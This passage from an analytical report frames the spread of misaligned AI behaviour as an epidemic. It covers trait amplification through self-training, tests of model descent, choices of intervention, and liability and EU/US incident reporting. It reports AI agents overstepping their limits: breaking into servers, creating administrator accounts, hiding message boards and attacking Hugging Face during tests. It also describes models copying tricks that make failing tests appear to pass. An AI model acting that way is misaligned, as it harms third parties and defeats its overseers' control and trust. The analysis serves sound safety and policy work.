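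Teachers that show a trait equally strongly can still differ in how much they pass on. Eight teachers, trained identically except for the random seed, all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their outputs that passed the numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered mostly in words, so its first student had very little to train on and the trait disappeared. The researchers had chosen two of the three successful teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the trait's slow decline in these chains may not be typical.

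### Training a model on its own outputs

If a model trains on what it has written, a slight tendency might grow stronger each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits: misalignment, flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a mystical "bliss" whose sample text closely resembles the Spiral personas. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.)

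In one study, researchers first trained a model on examples of a trait, then used its outputs to train the next model, and repeated this for several cycles. An AI judge scored each model's answers for the trait on a scale of 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

| Training method | What each new model learned from | Usual result |
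|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Its predecessor's answers to requests for advice | The trait persisted or faded |
| Document training | Free-form documents written by its predecessor | The trait persisted or faded, with amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Preference training, starting afresh each time | Pairs of answers, with its predecessor's marked as better than the original model's | The trait mostly persisted or faded |
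| Preference training, continuing from the predecessor's weights | The same kind of pairs | The trait often grew stronger |

Traits rarely grew under supervised fine-tuning, and the exceptions were hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seeds, the trait never grew. Growth also tended to ruin the model's writing, and one such model ended up producing little but emojis. With enough data, however, bliss persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

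Continued preference training is more worrying, because some models became much more superstitious while remaining fairly coherent. Developers who keep updating one model on user feedback do something similar, and users may consistently prefer flattery. But the experiments were small, with only 12 test questions per trait, models from two families and far less data than a commercial developer would use.

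These results don't rule out that models amplify behaviours in the epidemiological sense, in which an amplifying host produces many new cases. Roe and colleagues instead measured whether a trait gets stronger. If developers trained 50 models on one teacher's outputs and every student showed the trait exactly as strongly as the teacher, the trait wouldn't have grown by this measure, but there would be 50 new cases. In the experiments each model had only one successor, so the number of cases per generation couldn't rise. To call a model an amplifier, an investigator would need to know how many other models were trained on its outputs and what share of them acquired the behaviour.

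Where traits did get stronger, the training procedure was more responsible than the model. The same small Qwen model amplified a trait under continued preference training but mostly did not when each cycle started afresh. The pressure to amplify the trait came from the researchers' rule that the newest model's answers were always better, just as flawed exercises rewarded cheating in OpenAI's training runs.

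### Testing whether one model descends from another

Developers don't always disclose what they built a model from, so researchers have devised tests of descent. Anyone who has both models' weights can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, while models trained separately start from different random numbers and don't end up with matching weights. A shared architecture is much weaker evidence of descent than similar weights. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a developer's discovery that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, had the architecture of Meta's LLaMA with two components renamed. This suggests that the architecture was borrowed, but it doesn't show that anyone copied the weights. Comparing weights can miss distillation, because a student built on another base can learn from a teacher's text without sharing its weights.

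Many companies keep their weights secret, which leaves only the outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random fragments of text and calculate how often they choose the same next token:

μ = (prompts on which the two models agree) / (all prompts).

No fixed value of μ proves descent, since unrelated models also agree on some prompts. The researchers therefore also compare the suspect with a set of unrelated control models, and conclude that it descends from the candidate parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The test can give wrong results when two developers train on similar data, or when the controls are a poor match for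 the parent's speciality.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), a separate project from Krishna and Jain's, borrows a principle from scholars of medieval manuscripts. If two copies share an unusual error, they probably descend from the same earlier copy, but an error that any scribe might make is weak evidence. The researchers look for multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They then put 40 of these questions to the suspected descendant, with the options in different orders, and count how often it gives the same wrong answers.

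At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, Zhang and colleagues' method detected 87.8% of related pairs, while four rival methods detected at most 19.4%. Nikolić and colleagues' method, one of the four, did badly mainly because many of the models received their questions in different formats. When every model got the same plain format, it detected 81.6% of related pairs, compared with 89.8% for Zhang and colleagues' method. The other three still detected less than 14%.

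Even a 1% rate of false alarms is a problem when related pairs are rare. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 pairs of models, of which 100 are related. The test would find about 88 of the related pairs and wrongly link about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its positive results would be false.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri build whole family trees, a method they describe in *PhyloLM* (2024). They treat the opening of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of it. Every model completes 128 openings 32 times, which gives an estimate of how often it chooses each continuation. The similarity of two models is

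S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for a given continuation, and each sum runs over all openings and continuations. S is 1 if the models always have the same probabilities and 0 if they never choose the same continuation. A standard algorithm from genetics then turns the similarities into a tree.

The researchers applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models, and models from the same known family mostly clustered together. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B, the tree exactly matched the published history when the openings came from mathematical texts. When they came from computer code, the tree had the right shape but its root was in the wrong place, which can reverse which model appears to descend from which. Pythia, OPT and one of the Falcon models also appeared close together, although none of them descends from another. Their developers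 had all trained them on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

### Why descent doesn't prove inheritance

Even a perfect test of descent shows only that two models are related. A particular behaviour may have appeared after they separated. For example, a descent test should correctly trace the small model in Hu and colleagues' study to Qwen2.5-Coder, but the small model learned to cheat when the researchers trained it.

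Investigators can start by comparing related models. If the parent and most of its descendants show a behaviour, while other model families don't, the descendants probably inherited it through the weights. If only one branch shows it, that branch's later training is the more likely cause. Related models aren't always independent evidence, because ten fine-tuned versions of one model may all have inherited the behaviour from a single event.

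Comparing related models isn't enough to show whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from data the whole family shares. To distinguish the two, an investigator needs an unrelated model trained on the same data and a copy of the suspect model retrained without the suspect data. In the table, the suspect data are another model's outputs, added after the model split from its parent.

| Where the behaviour came from | Parent | Unrelated model trained on the same later data | Same model retrained without the suspect data |
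|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's weights | Shows it | Doesn't show it | Still shows it |
| Open examples in the other model's outputs | Doesn't show it | Shows it | Doesn't show it |
| Subliminal learning from a related model's outputs | Doesn't show it | Shows it weakly or not at all | Doesn't show it |
| Other text in the same data | Doesn't show it | Shows it | Still shows it |
| Rewards in the model's own training | Doesn't show it | Shows it only if given the same rewards | Still shows it |

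Subliminal learning makes testing an unrelated model less reliable. If that model doesn't acquire the behaviour from the same data, the behaviour may have been inherited through the weights, or the data may have carried a trait that only related models pick up easily. Retraining can distinguish these explanations, even if the parent model is no longer available to test.

When retraining, the developer would have to remove all of the suspected teacher's text, since deleting only the passages that mention the behaviour could leave a subliminal signal behind. The developer should replace it with similar text from a clean model, as in the control for the owl experiment, to keep the amount of training the same. Roe and colleagues' results often changed with the random seed, so one retrained copy wouldn't be enough.

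Outsiders often don't know whether two models were trained on the same data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes an earlier method that could help. It checks whether a model does better on a particular developer's training text than on similar text that the developer didn't use.

### Chatbots that claim to be another company's product

Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to identify OpenAI as its developer and referred a user who asked for technical details to an OpenAI page. People suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said that the two models had similar training data, including pages with links to OpenAI.

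Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. Because the outputs of these models differed considerably from those of the models they claimed to be, the researchers ruled out reuse and attributed the mistakes to hallucination. The difference is good evidence against simple rebranding but much weaker evidence against copying through data, because a model could learn the sentence "I am ChatGPT" from a small number of conversations and still write quite differently in general. Those conversations could come from deliberate distillation or from chats that people had posted online, and the model's outputs would look much the same either way.

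Some of the examples may have even simpler causes. Google's Bard said that Baidu had developed it, but only after a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu was its developer. The user had supplied the name, so Bard didn't, strictly speaking, originate the false claim in that session. GPT-4 has identified itself as GPT-3. Inheritance is plausible because OpenAI made both models, but the web probably also contained a lot of text about GPT-3 when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which could explain the mistake too.

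More recent results show that a model's family name says little about how often it will claim a false identity. Krishna and Jain questioned 16 models indirectly about who they were, and the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0 to 82%. It was 61% for Kimi-K2.5 but 11% for its successor, Kimi-K2.6, and it fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their own identity. If so, the text that taught the older versions a false name could still be in the training data, with the additional training hiding its effect.

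Neither study retrained a model, so neither can show where the false names came from. A developer could find out by training several small copies of its model, some without conversations collected from ChatGPT, some without web pages that quote it, and some without either. If the false name disappeared only when the conversations were missing, distillation would be the likely source. If it disappeared only when the web pages were missing, an explanation like iFlytek's would be right. If it disappeared only when both were missing, either source alone would have been enough to teach the model the wrong name.

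## Choosing where to intervene

Attribution can be slow and expensive, especially when it requires retraining a model, so it is worth doing only if the answer changes what a developer does next. It often does, because each cause has its own remedy.

| What the evidence shows | Matching measure | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| One model starts most cases | Retrain it, change its instructions or withdraw it | The number of seeds |
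| A model readily copies other sessions | Train it to check inherited work | Its adoption rate |
| Sessions reach one another through an unintended channel | Close the channel | The contact rate |
| Sessions keep misbehaving for a long time | Detect and reset them sooner | The time each one spends spreading |
| Cases restart from files or memories | Delete or quarantine the stored text | Exposure to past sessions |
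| The task or grader rewards the behaviour | Repair the task or grader | Seeds and adoption |

Some measures require much more knowledge of the source than others, as *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* points out for disease. Vaccinating people against yellow fever works without any knowledge of the reservoir. Fencing wild game away from cattle to stop foot-and-mouth disease requires knowing which animals infect the cattle. Acting on the reservoir itself requires the most knowledge, because clearing the infection from a population that doesn't maintain it leaves it circulating in one that does. Among AI systems, training every model to resist bad examples is most like vaccination, and retraining a suspected originator is most like treating a reservoir.

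Closing a channel is the easiest measure to check. When Wu and colleagues switched off the network of the environment that had received their test message, the message no longer arrived, and the environment could still run its own commands. Building agents that resist harmful behaviour passed on by other agents is harder. Wu and colleagues propose training agents on misleading plans from earlier agents, so that an agent compares inherited work with its original task and its own permissions, but they haven't tested whether this works. Verifying the sender's identity isn't enough, since a trusted sender may itself have adopted the behaviour.

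### The two-model example under each measure

In the invented example, model A started nine chains a month and model B started one, but B did most of the copying. To see what a measure would do, we change the rates and work out the cases again. Halving B's adoption rate, for instance, halves the number of new B cases that each case causes, from 0.6 to 0.3 for a case of A and from 0.7 to 0.35 for a case of B. If *a* and *b* are the monthly cases of each model, then

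*a* = 9 + 0.3*a* + 0.2*b*

*b* = 1 + 0.3*a* + 0.35*b*,

which gives about 15 cases of A and 9 of B. The table shows the results for this and other measures, rounded.

| Measure | Cases of A | Cases of B | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Halve A's origination | 17 | 38 | 55 |
| Halve A's adoption | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Halve the time B's sessions spend spreading | 15 | 15 | 31 |
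| Halve B's adoption | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Halve adoption in both models | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Cut all contact between A and B | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Stop A from originating | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Stop A from originating and halve B's adoption | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Stopping model A from originating the behaviour is the best single measure, but only if the fix is nearly perfect. A's origination rate would have to fall by about 85% to help as much as halving model B's adoption. Halving adoption in both models does better still, and a developer could do that without knowing which model starts the behaviour.

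Withdrawing A, the model that started 90% of the chains, would leave only about 3 cases a month if nothing replaced it. But suppose that B took over A's work, and that B's sessions are twice as likely as A's to adopt the behaviour from the same contact. Each case of B used to cause 0.7 new cases of B and 0.2 of A. It would now cause 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 new cases of B, so the behaviour could sustain itself, and withdrawing A would have made the problem worse.

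### When the behaviour sustains itself

In the second version of the example, each case of B causes 0.9 new cases of B, and the reproduction number is about 1.06. Stopping A from originating the behaviour doesn't change that number, but it does delay a large outbreak. Under the same Poisson assumption as before, one would begin after about a month on average with ten seeds a month, and after about nine months with only B's one seed a month.

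To prevent a large outbreak, a developer has to reduce copying. *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) introduced a quantity, now called the type-reproduction number, *T*, for calculating how much reduction is enough when control efforts target only some hosts. In *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania*, for example, *T* for dogs is the number of dogs infected as a result of one rabid dog, either directly or through a chain of animals of other species. *T* does not include cases that those dogs go on to cause.

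For model B, the formula is

T_B = K_BB + K_AB × K_BA / (1 − K_AA).

The first term is the number of B cases that one case of B causes directly. The second covers the detour through A. One case of B causes K_AB cases of A, each of which grows into a chain of 1/(1 − K_AA) cases of A on average, and each case in that chain causes K_BA new cases of B. With the numbers in the example,

T_B = 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 1.07.

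Both terms shrink in proportion to B's adoption rate, so reducing that rate by 1 − 1/T_B, or about 7%, brings the reproduction number down to 1. The same calculation for A gives a *T* of 1.5, so A's adoption rate would have to fall by a third.

B is the better target here, even though A has the larger *T*, because most of A's *T* comes from spread through B. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015), in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*, found the same pattern for two animal hosts. If neither host can sustain an infection alone but together they can, the host with the larger *T* spreads it less well among its own kind, and the other is the better target. If B could sustain the behaviour alone, no change to A would be enough to stop it. *Structure of epidemic models* gives this rule for any two groups.

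Getting the reproduction number just below 1 would still leave many cases, because new seeds keep arriving. In the example, cases settle at about 300 a month with a 10% cut in B's adoption and about 77 with a 20% cut. Origination matters a great deal once copying is under control, because stopping A's seeds as well would reduce these totals to 36 and 9.

A developer therefore needs to know which version of the example applies. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* points out that an infection sustained by outside exposure calls for a completely different strategy from one that sustains itself. Case counts can't distinguish the two versions, because of the pseudo-endemic pattern described earlier. The difference can also be small. If each case of B reaches ten other B sessions, the two versions differ only in whether 7% or 9% of those sessions adopt the behaviour.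 Telling these rates apart reliably would take more than 1,000 monitored exposures.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack included most of the measures in the first table. They depended on attribution to different degrees.

| Date in July | What OpenAI did | What it had to know |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Rebuilt the shared server, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that agents had used | That agents had taken over the server |
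| 20 | Stopped the ExploitGym tests, blocked agents' access to the server and at first denied them all outbound network access | Which test and server were involved |
| 20 | Disabled 311 storage areas used for message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created | Where agents had left things |
| 23–29 | Shut down the internal research model's family and locked away its weights | Which model drove the attack |
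| 25 | Stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it | Which model drove the attack, and which models descended from it |

Stopping the tests and closing off the server would have been right whichever model had started the behaviour. The measures of 5–6 July also didn't depend on knowing which model it was, but they were too narrow, because agents could still write to the new server and soon built another board on it.

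Shutting down the model's relatives made sense only if the tendency was in the weights. This was a reasonable inference because the model had trained while the old board existed, but OpenAI hasn't published the comparison with an earlier copy that would test it. The shutdown also depended on good records of which models descended from which. On 29 July, six days after recording the family as shut down, OpenAI found and stopped another version that was still running.

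Containment by lineage left GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents, available to the public. It also would not have stopped the agents that regained control of the server on 19 July, because they ran on a different internal model. Removing the keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the server would have stopped them.

We can't tell from the outcome which measures worked. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before most of them began, and OpenAI then changed many things within a few days.

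The best evidence for any single measure comes from the preliminary experiments mentioned earlier, in which Codex's software and instructions cut attacks on systems outside the task by more than 99%. That measure doesn't depend on attribution. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Developers can't always use that setup, because tests like ExploitGym involve removing safeguards to find out what a model can do.

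OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detecting a past incident is an easier test than detecting a new one, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened. But this kind of monitoring can catch both systems that originate a harmful behaviour and systems that copy it.

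### Cleaning training data and memory

The obvious measure against harmful behaviour that passes through training data is to filter the data. OpenAI plans to get better at identifying and removing synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour, but it has published no results.

How much attribution a filter needs depends on how the behaviour spreads. If the data contain open examples of cheating, a developer can remove them without knowing which model wrote them. If the trait passes through unrelated text, as the preference for owls did, the developer has to discard everything the suspect model wrote, which requires a record of where each text came from. The developer should first discard text from models closely related to the new one, because it is the most likely to carry the trait. That could be expensive for a company that relies on its own models for synthetic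 data.

Testing the teacher before it writes any training data takes less work. OpenAI says it will extend its alignment tests to models it uses only as teachers for distillation. Those tests should use several different prompts, since a model can have a trait that one prompt doesn't reveal. Neither filtering nor testing teachers helps if the model learned the behaviour from its own rewards. The developer then has to repair the exercises, or the next model will learn the same behaviour even if its data is clean.

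Stored memories raise a similar problem after training. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers an AI that is mostly well behaved at release but occasionally writes a harmful idea into a memory that later sessions read. Its proposals include splitting the memory into independent banks, keeping it in readable text, deleting it periodically and repeating safety audits during deployment. It also suggests that a copy of the model with no access to the memory could monitor the copies that use it. This monitor can't pick up the idea from the memory, but it may also lack the context to recognise a bad action.

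When Redwood Research published these proposals, it called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. The experiments with shared files and planted ideas have since shown that stored text can restart a behaviour after every session has ended, but they don't show which of these defences would work best. Deleting memory requires the least knowledge of where a behaviour started, but it also destroys useful information and the evidence of who wrote what.

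### A warning from badgers

Acting against a host that spreads an infection can still backfire. Badgers carry bovine tuberculosis and can pass it to cattle. The English culling trial mentioned earlier, which ran from 1998 to 2005, tested whether killing badgers would protect herds. It used 30 areas in groups of three. One area in each group, chosen at random, had proactive culling, in which teams killed as many badgers as they could and returned about once a year. Another had reactive culling, in which teams killed badgers only after a local herd had a confirmed infection. The third had no culling.

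The trial's original analysis found 19% fewer confirmed herd infections inside the proactively culled areas than in areas without culling (95% confidence interval 6% to 29%). *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) reproduced this result. However, a companion paper by Mills and colleagues reported 29% more herd infections (5% to 58%) on land up to two kilometres outside the culled areas. Reactive culling ended early because an interim analysis in 2003 found more infected herds where it had taken place.

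The usual explanation is that culling disturbed the surviving badgers, so they ranged further and mixed more. The infection then spread among them, and each infected badger could reach more herds. The harm to neighbouring herds faded as the culls continued, and by the fourth annual cull the estimated overall effect was beneficial. In the epidemic model's terms, culling reduced the number of hosts but increased contact among those that remained. Something similar could happen when a company withdraws a chatbot and its users take their personas to another one.

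Researchers dispute the size of these effects. A statistical model that allows for more random variation estimates 14% fewer infections inside the culled areas and 10% more outside, but neither the benefit nor the harm is clearly different from zero. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that the culling had no effect on tuberculosis in cattle. *Bovine TB strategy review update*, an official review by Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025), concludes that the trial provides some evidence of a benefit, but less than the first analyses suggested.

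Badgers may also have been a less useful target than their share of infections suggested. Brooks-Pollock and Wood cite very uncertain estimates that badgers directly caused only 5.7% of cattle infections, but were responsible for 52% when later spread among cattle is included. In their model, which leaves out the disturbance caused by culling, each infected cow infects 0.94 others. At that rate, even ending all transmission among badgers would shorten the time needed to clear the disease from cattle only from 92 years to 64. Like the badgers, model A led to far more cases than it caused directly. But nearly all of A's chains came from its own seeds, so stopping them worked.

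### Acting before attribution is complete

The main argument for acting broadly at once is that cases accumulate during an investigation. If it takes two months to identify A as the originator in the first version of the example, halving adoption in both models immediately would prevent about 164 cases in that time. Stopping A afterwards would leave 10 cases a month, compared with 18 under halving, so a developer who had waited to stop A would need another 20 months to catch up. If the behaviour sustains itself, waiting does even more harm.

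These figures assume that the broad measure works and has no drawbacks. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences against malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. Closing every shared file would stop a lot of useful work. A broad response also makes it harder to learn what helped. England's farming industry began its own badger culls in 2013, and herd infections fell. But the authorities introduced other measures at the same time, including much wider use of a more sensitive blood test. Godfray and colleagues conclude that no statistical analysis can separate the effects of the culls from those of the other measures.

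The stronger case is for acting at once, using measures that are easy to reverse and work whichever model is to blame. These include pausing the task, closing unintended channels, correcting a grader that accepts cheats and having honest agents post warnings. Developers can test some of these measures by introducing them in stages. Wu and colleagues suggest comparing groups of agents that have resistance training, isolation, both or neither. This would show how much each measure contributes while giving most of the agents some protection.

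Developers should usually wait for better evidence before withdrawing or retraining a particular model, unless the harm is severe and that model is plainly involved, as OpenAI's was. Even then, they should keep a copy. OpenAI saved the old server's storage before rebuilding it and moved the research model's weights to restricted storage. Without the weights, nobody could later rerun the model to find out whether the behaviour came from its weights or from its tasks.

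## Who should answer for a behaviour that spread

A developer can act before anyone knows where a behaviour started, but people who have lost money because of it will want to know who should pay. Suppose lab A is testing its coding model on another company's server. The model invents a trick that makes failing tests appear to pass, and leaves the code in a shared file. Sessions of lab B's model, working for paying customers, read the file and use the trick in a thousand programs, some of which later fail. The customers could plausibly blame lab A, lab B, the server company or any user who passed the trick along.

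### Four parties to one cheat

Lab A is arguably responsible because there would have been nothing to copy without its model. It is also the only party that could have examined how the behaviour arose. If its training rewarded cheating, as some of OpenAI's exercises did, it helped create the tendency, and no other company could have noticed or corrected it. This argument is much weaker if the trick was a one-off, because ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal behaviour that rare.

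Lab B's model did nearly all the damage, and lab B had a better chance of foreseeing it. The small samples of Wu and colleagues showed that a tendency to copy a behaviour is far easier to detect than a tendency to start one. Copying is also avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Here that is probably lab B. But lab B's customers write the model's instructions and decide which files it can read, so a customer whose instructions encouraged cheating would share the blame.

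Only the server company can see both labs' sessions, and it can cut the contact between them. Its responsibility is greatest if its server also grades the work and marks cheats as accepted, which encourages other sessions to copy them. But a server's owner can also be a victim. The German wiki's moderator kept deleting the posts of OpenAI's agents, and it would be odd to hold the wiki responsible for the ones that survived. EU law generally shields hosting companies from liability for illegal content unless they know about it and fail to remove it promptly. By the same reasoning, the server company would answer for copies made after someone had warned it.

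Now suppose a user had pasted the trick from A's chatbot into B's. People are the only participants who can clearly intend harm, and someone who spreads a cheat knowing what it does deserves some of the blame. But many of those who posted seeds for Spiral personas believed they were helping a conscious being, and some were unwell. Blaming users also doesn't excuse lab B, because its model could get the same text from someone else.

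On these facts, lab B bears the most responsibility. That could change if lab A had known about the trick and kept quiet, because a warning takes little effort and can greatly reduce copying.

### What counts as a cause

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. By this test, nearly everyone caused the thousand copies. In the first version of the earlier two-model example, stopping A from originating the behaviour would have prevented 90 of the 100 monthly cases, removing B would have prevented 87, and cutting all contact between them would have prevented 84. These add up to 261 cases when only 100 occurred, so the test can identify causes but can't divide responsibility among them.

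Some of B's sessions would also have cheated without seeing A's file. If a share *p* of clean sessions cheats and a share *r* of exposed sessions does, the fraction of cheating among exposed sessions that depended on the exposure is

(*r* − *p*) / *r*.

With Vaid's rates for gpt-4.1 (9% and 86%), A's file would account for about 900 of the thousand copies, and with those for gpt-5.6-luna (44% and 96%), about 540. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so either figure would be enough to blame A for any particular copy. If gpt-5.6-luna's clean rate were 50% instead of 44%, A's share would fall to 48% and A would owe nothing. Some US courts apply similar reasoning in drug and chemical cases, requiring evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk.

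Lab A might argue that B's behaviour was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the chain between the first act and the harm. In US law, a later event usually breaks the chain only if it was unforeseeable. It is becoming hard to argue that B's behaviour was unforeseeable, because experiments published in 2026 show that models readily copy one another's cheats. The doctrine also fits AI badly, because it developed for people's choices and for natural events such as storms, and a session is neither. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the related defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that someone else was at fault.

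Under joint liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of several defendants, who then split the cost among themselves. This makes most sense when nobody can divide the harm. If agents from both labs had crashed the server with their combined traffic, nobody could tell which part of the outage each lab caused. A thousand faulty programs are easy to count, so a court could assign them one by one. Joint liability would help a customer if lab B were bankrupt, but it could also make lab A pay for a thousand copies of something its model did once. Many US states have limited joint liability partly to prevent results like this.

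### When nobody can identify the source

If the server company kept no logs, the customers might never find out whose model started the cheating. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills. One manufacturer had already left the case by showing it began making DES only after she was born.

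Market-share liability worked because the companies' pills had the same formula and so carried the same risk, but AI models don't all carry the same risk. The table uses invented figures for three labs whose models all had access to the server.

| Lab | Share of sessions | Origination rate per 100,000 sessions | Share of expected starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 19% |
| C | 30% | 2 | 19% |
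| D | 10% | 20 | 62% |

Under a simple market-share rule, lab D would pay 10% of the damages although its model probably started the cheating. A court could use the last column instead, but it would need origination rates for the tasks and instructions on that server. Different instructions can change those rates enormously, so the labs' experts could easily dispute them. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers' conduct varied.

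The rule also covers only the start of the outbreak. Even if nobody could identify the originator, lab B's logs might show that its model made the thousand copies.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act places its main duty to report AI incidents of this kind on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The deadlines are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's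 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis.

Under the Code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the 15-day deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a lab that investigates quickly will face its deadline sooner. The reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents, not to near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Lab A's single cheat would probably be a near miss at most, so Lab B might have to report the thousand copies while the event that started them went unreported.

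The biggest dispute is whether these duties cover models that a company has never released. This matters because an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company has "placed on the market", and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, concludes that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

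*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the opposing arguments. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Pistillo argues that when a company builds an unreleased model into such a system, the model should count as placed on the market too. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but that exemption wouldn't cover a model that also did a company's everyday work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

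Even Pistillo's reading might not cover the Hugging Face attack, because he accepts that testing before a model goes into internal use is probably exempt, and the agents were taking a test. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, an unnamed Commission official says the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Scannell considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

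OpenAI could have had a duty to report because of GPT-5.6 Sol alone, whatever the status of the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the other 5% of attacking agents and was publicly available, and the Code's definition of a model includes versions without safeguards. The same narrow reading would produce an odd result in the invented case. If lab A's model was unreleased and lab B's was on the market, only lab B, whose model copied the cheat, would have to report anything.

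### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Later that month, it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

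OpenAI and Anthropic attracted closer attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. One of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

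Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. In early December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not found that either company broke the law.

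The AI Office's powers to obtain evidence may matter more for attribution than the fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can demand information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate a model directly with the help of independent experts. Companies must give it access or face a fine. If the Act covers OpenAI's research model, the AI Office could arrange the test that outsiders can't run, a comparison of the model with a copy saved before the first message board.

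### American reporting duties

When Nolan wrote about the German wiki in September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose that kind of incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Unlike the EU's Act, it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover the wiki incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety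 incidents within 72 hours.

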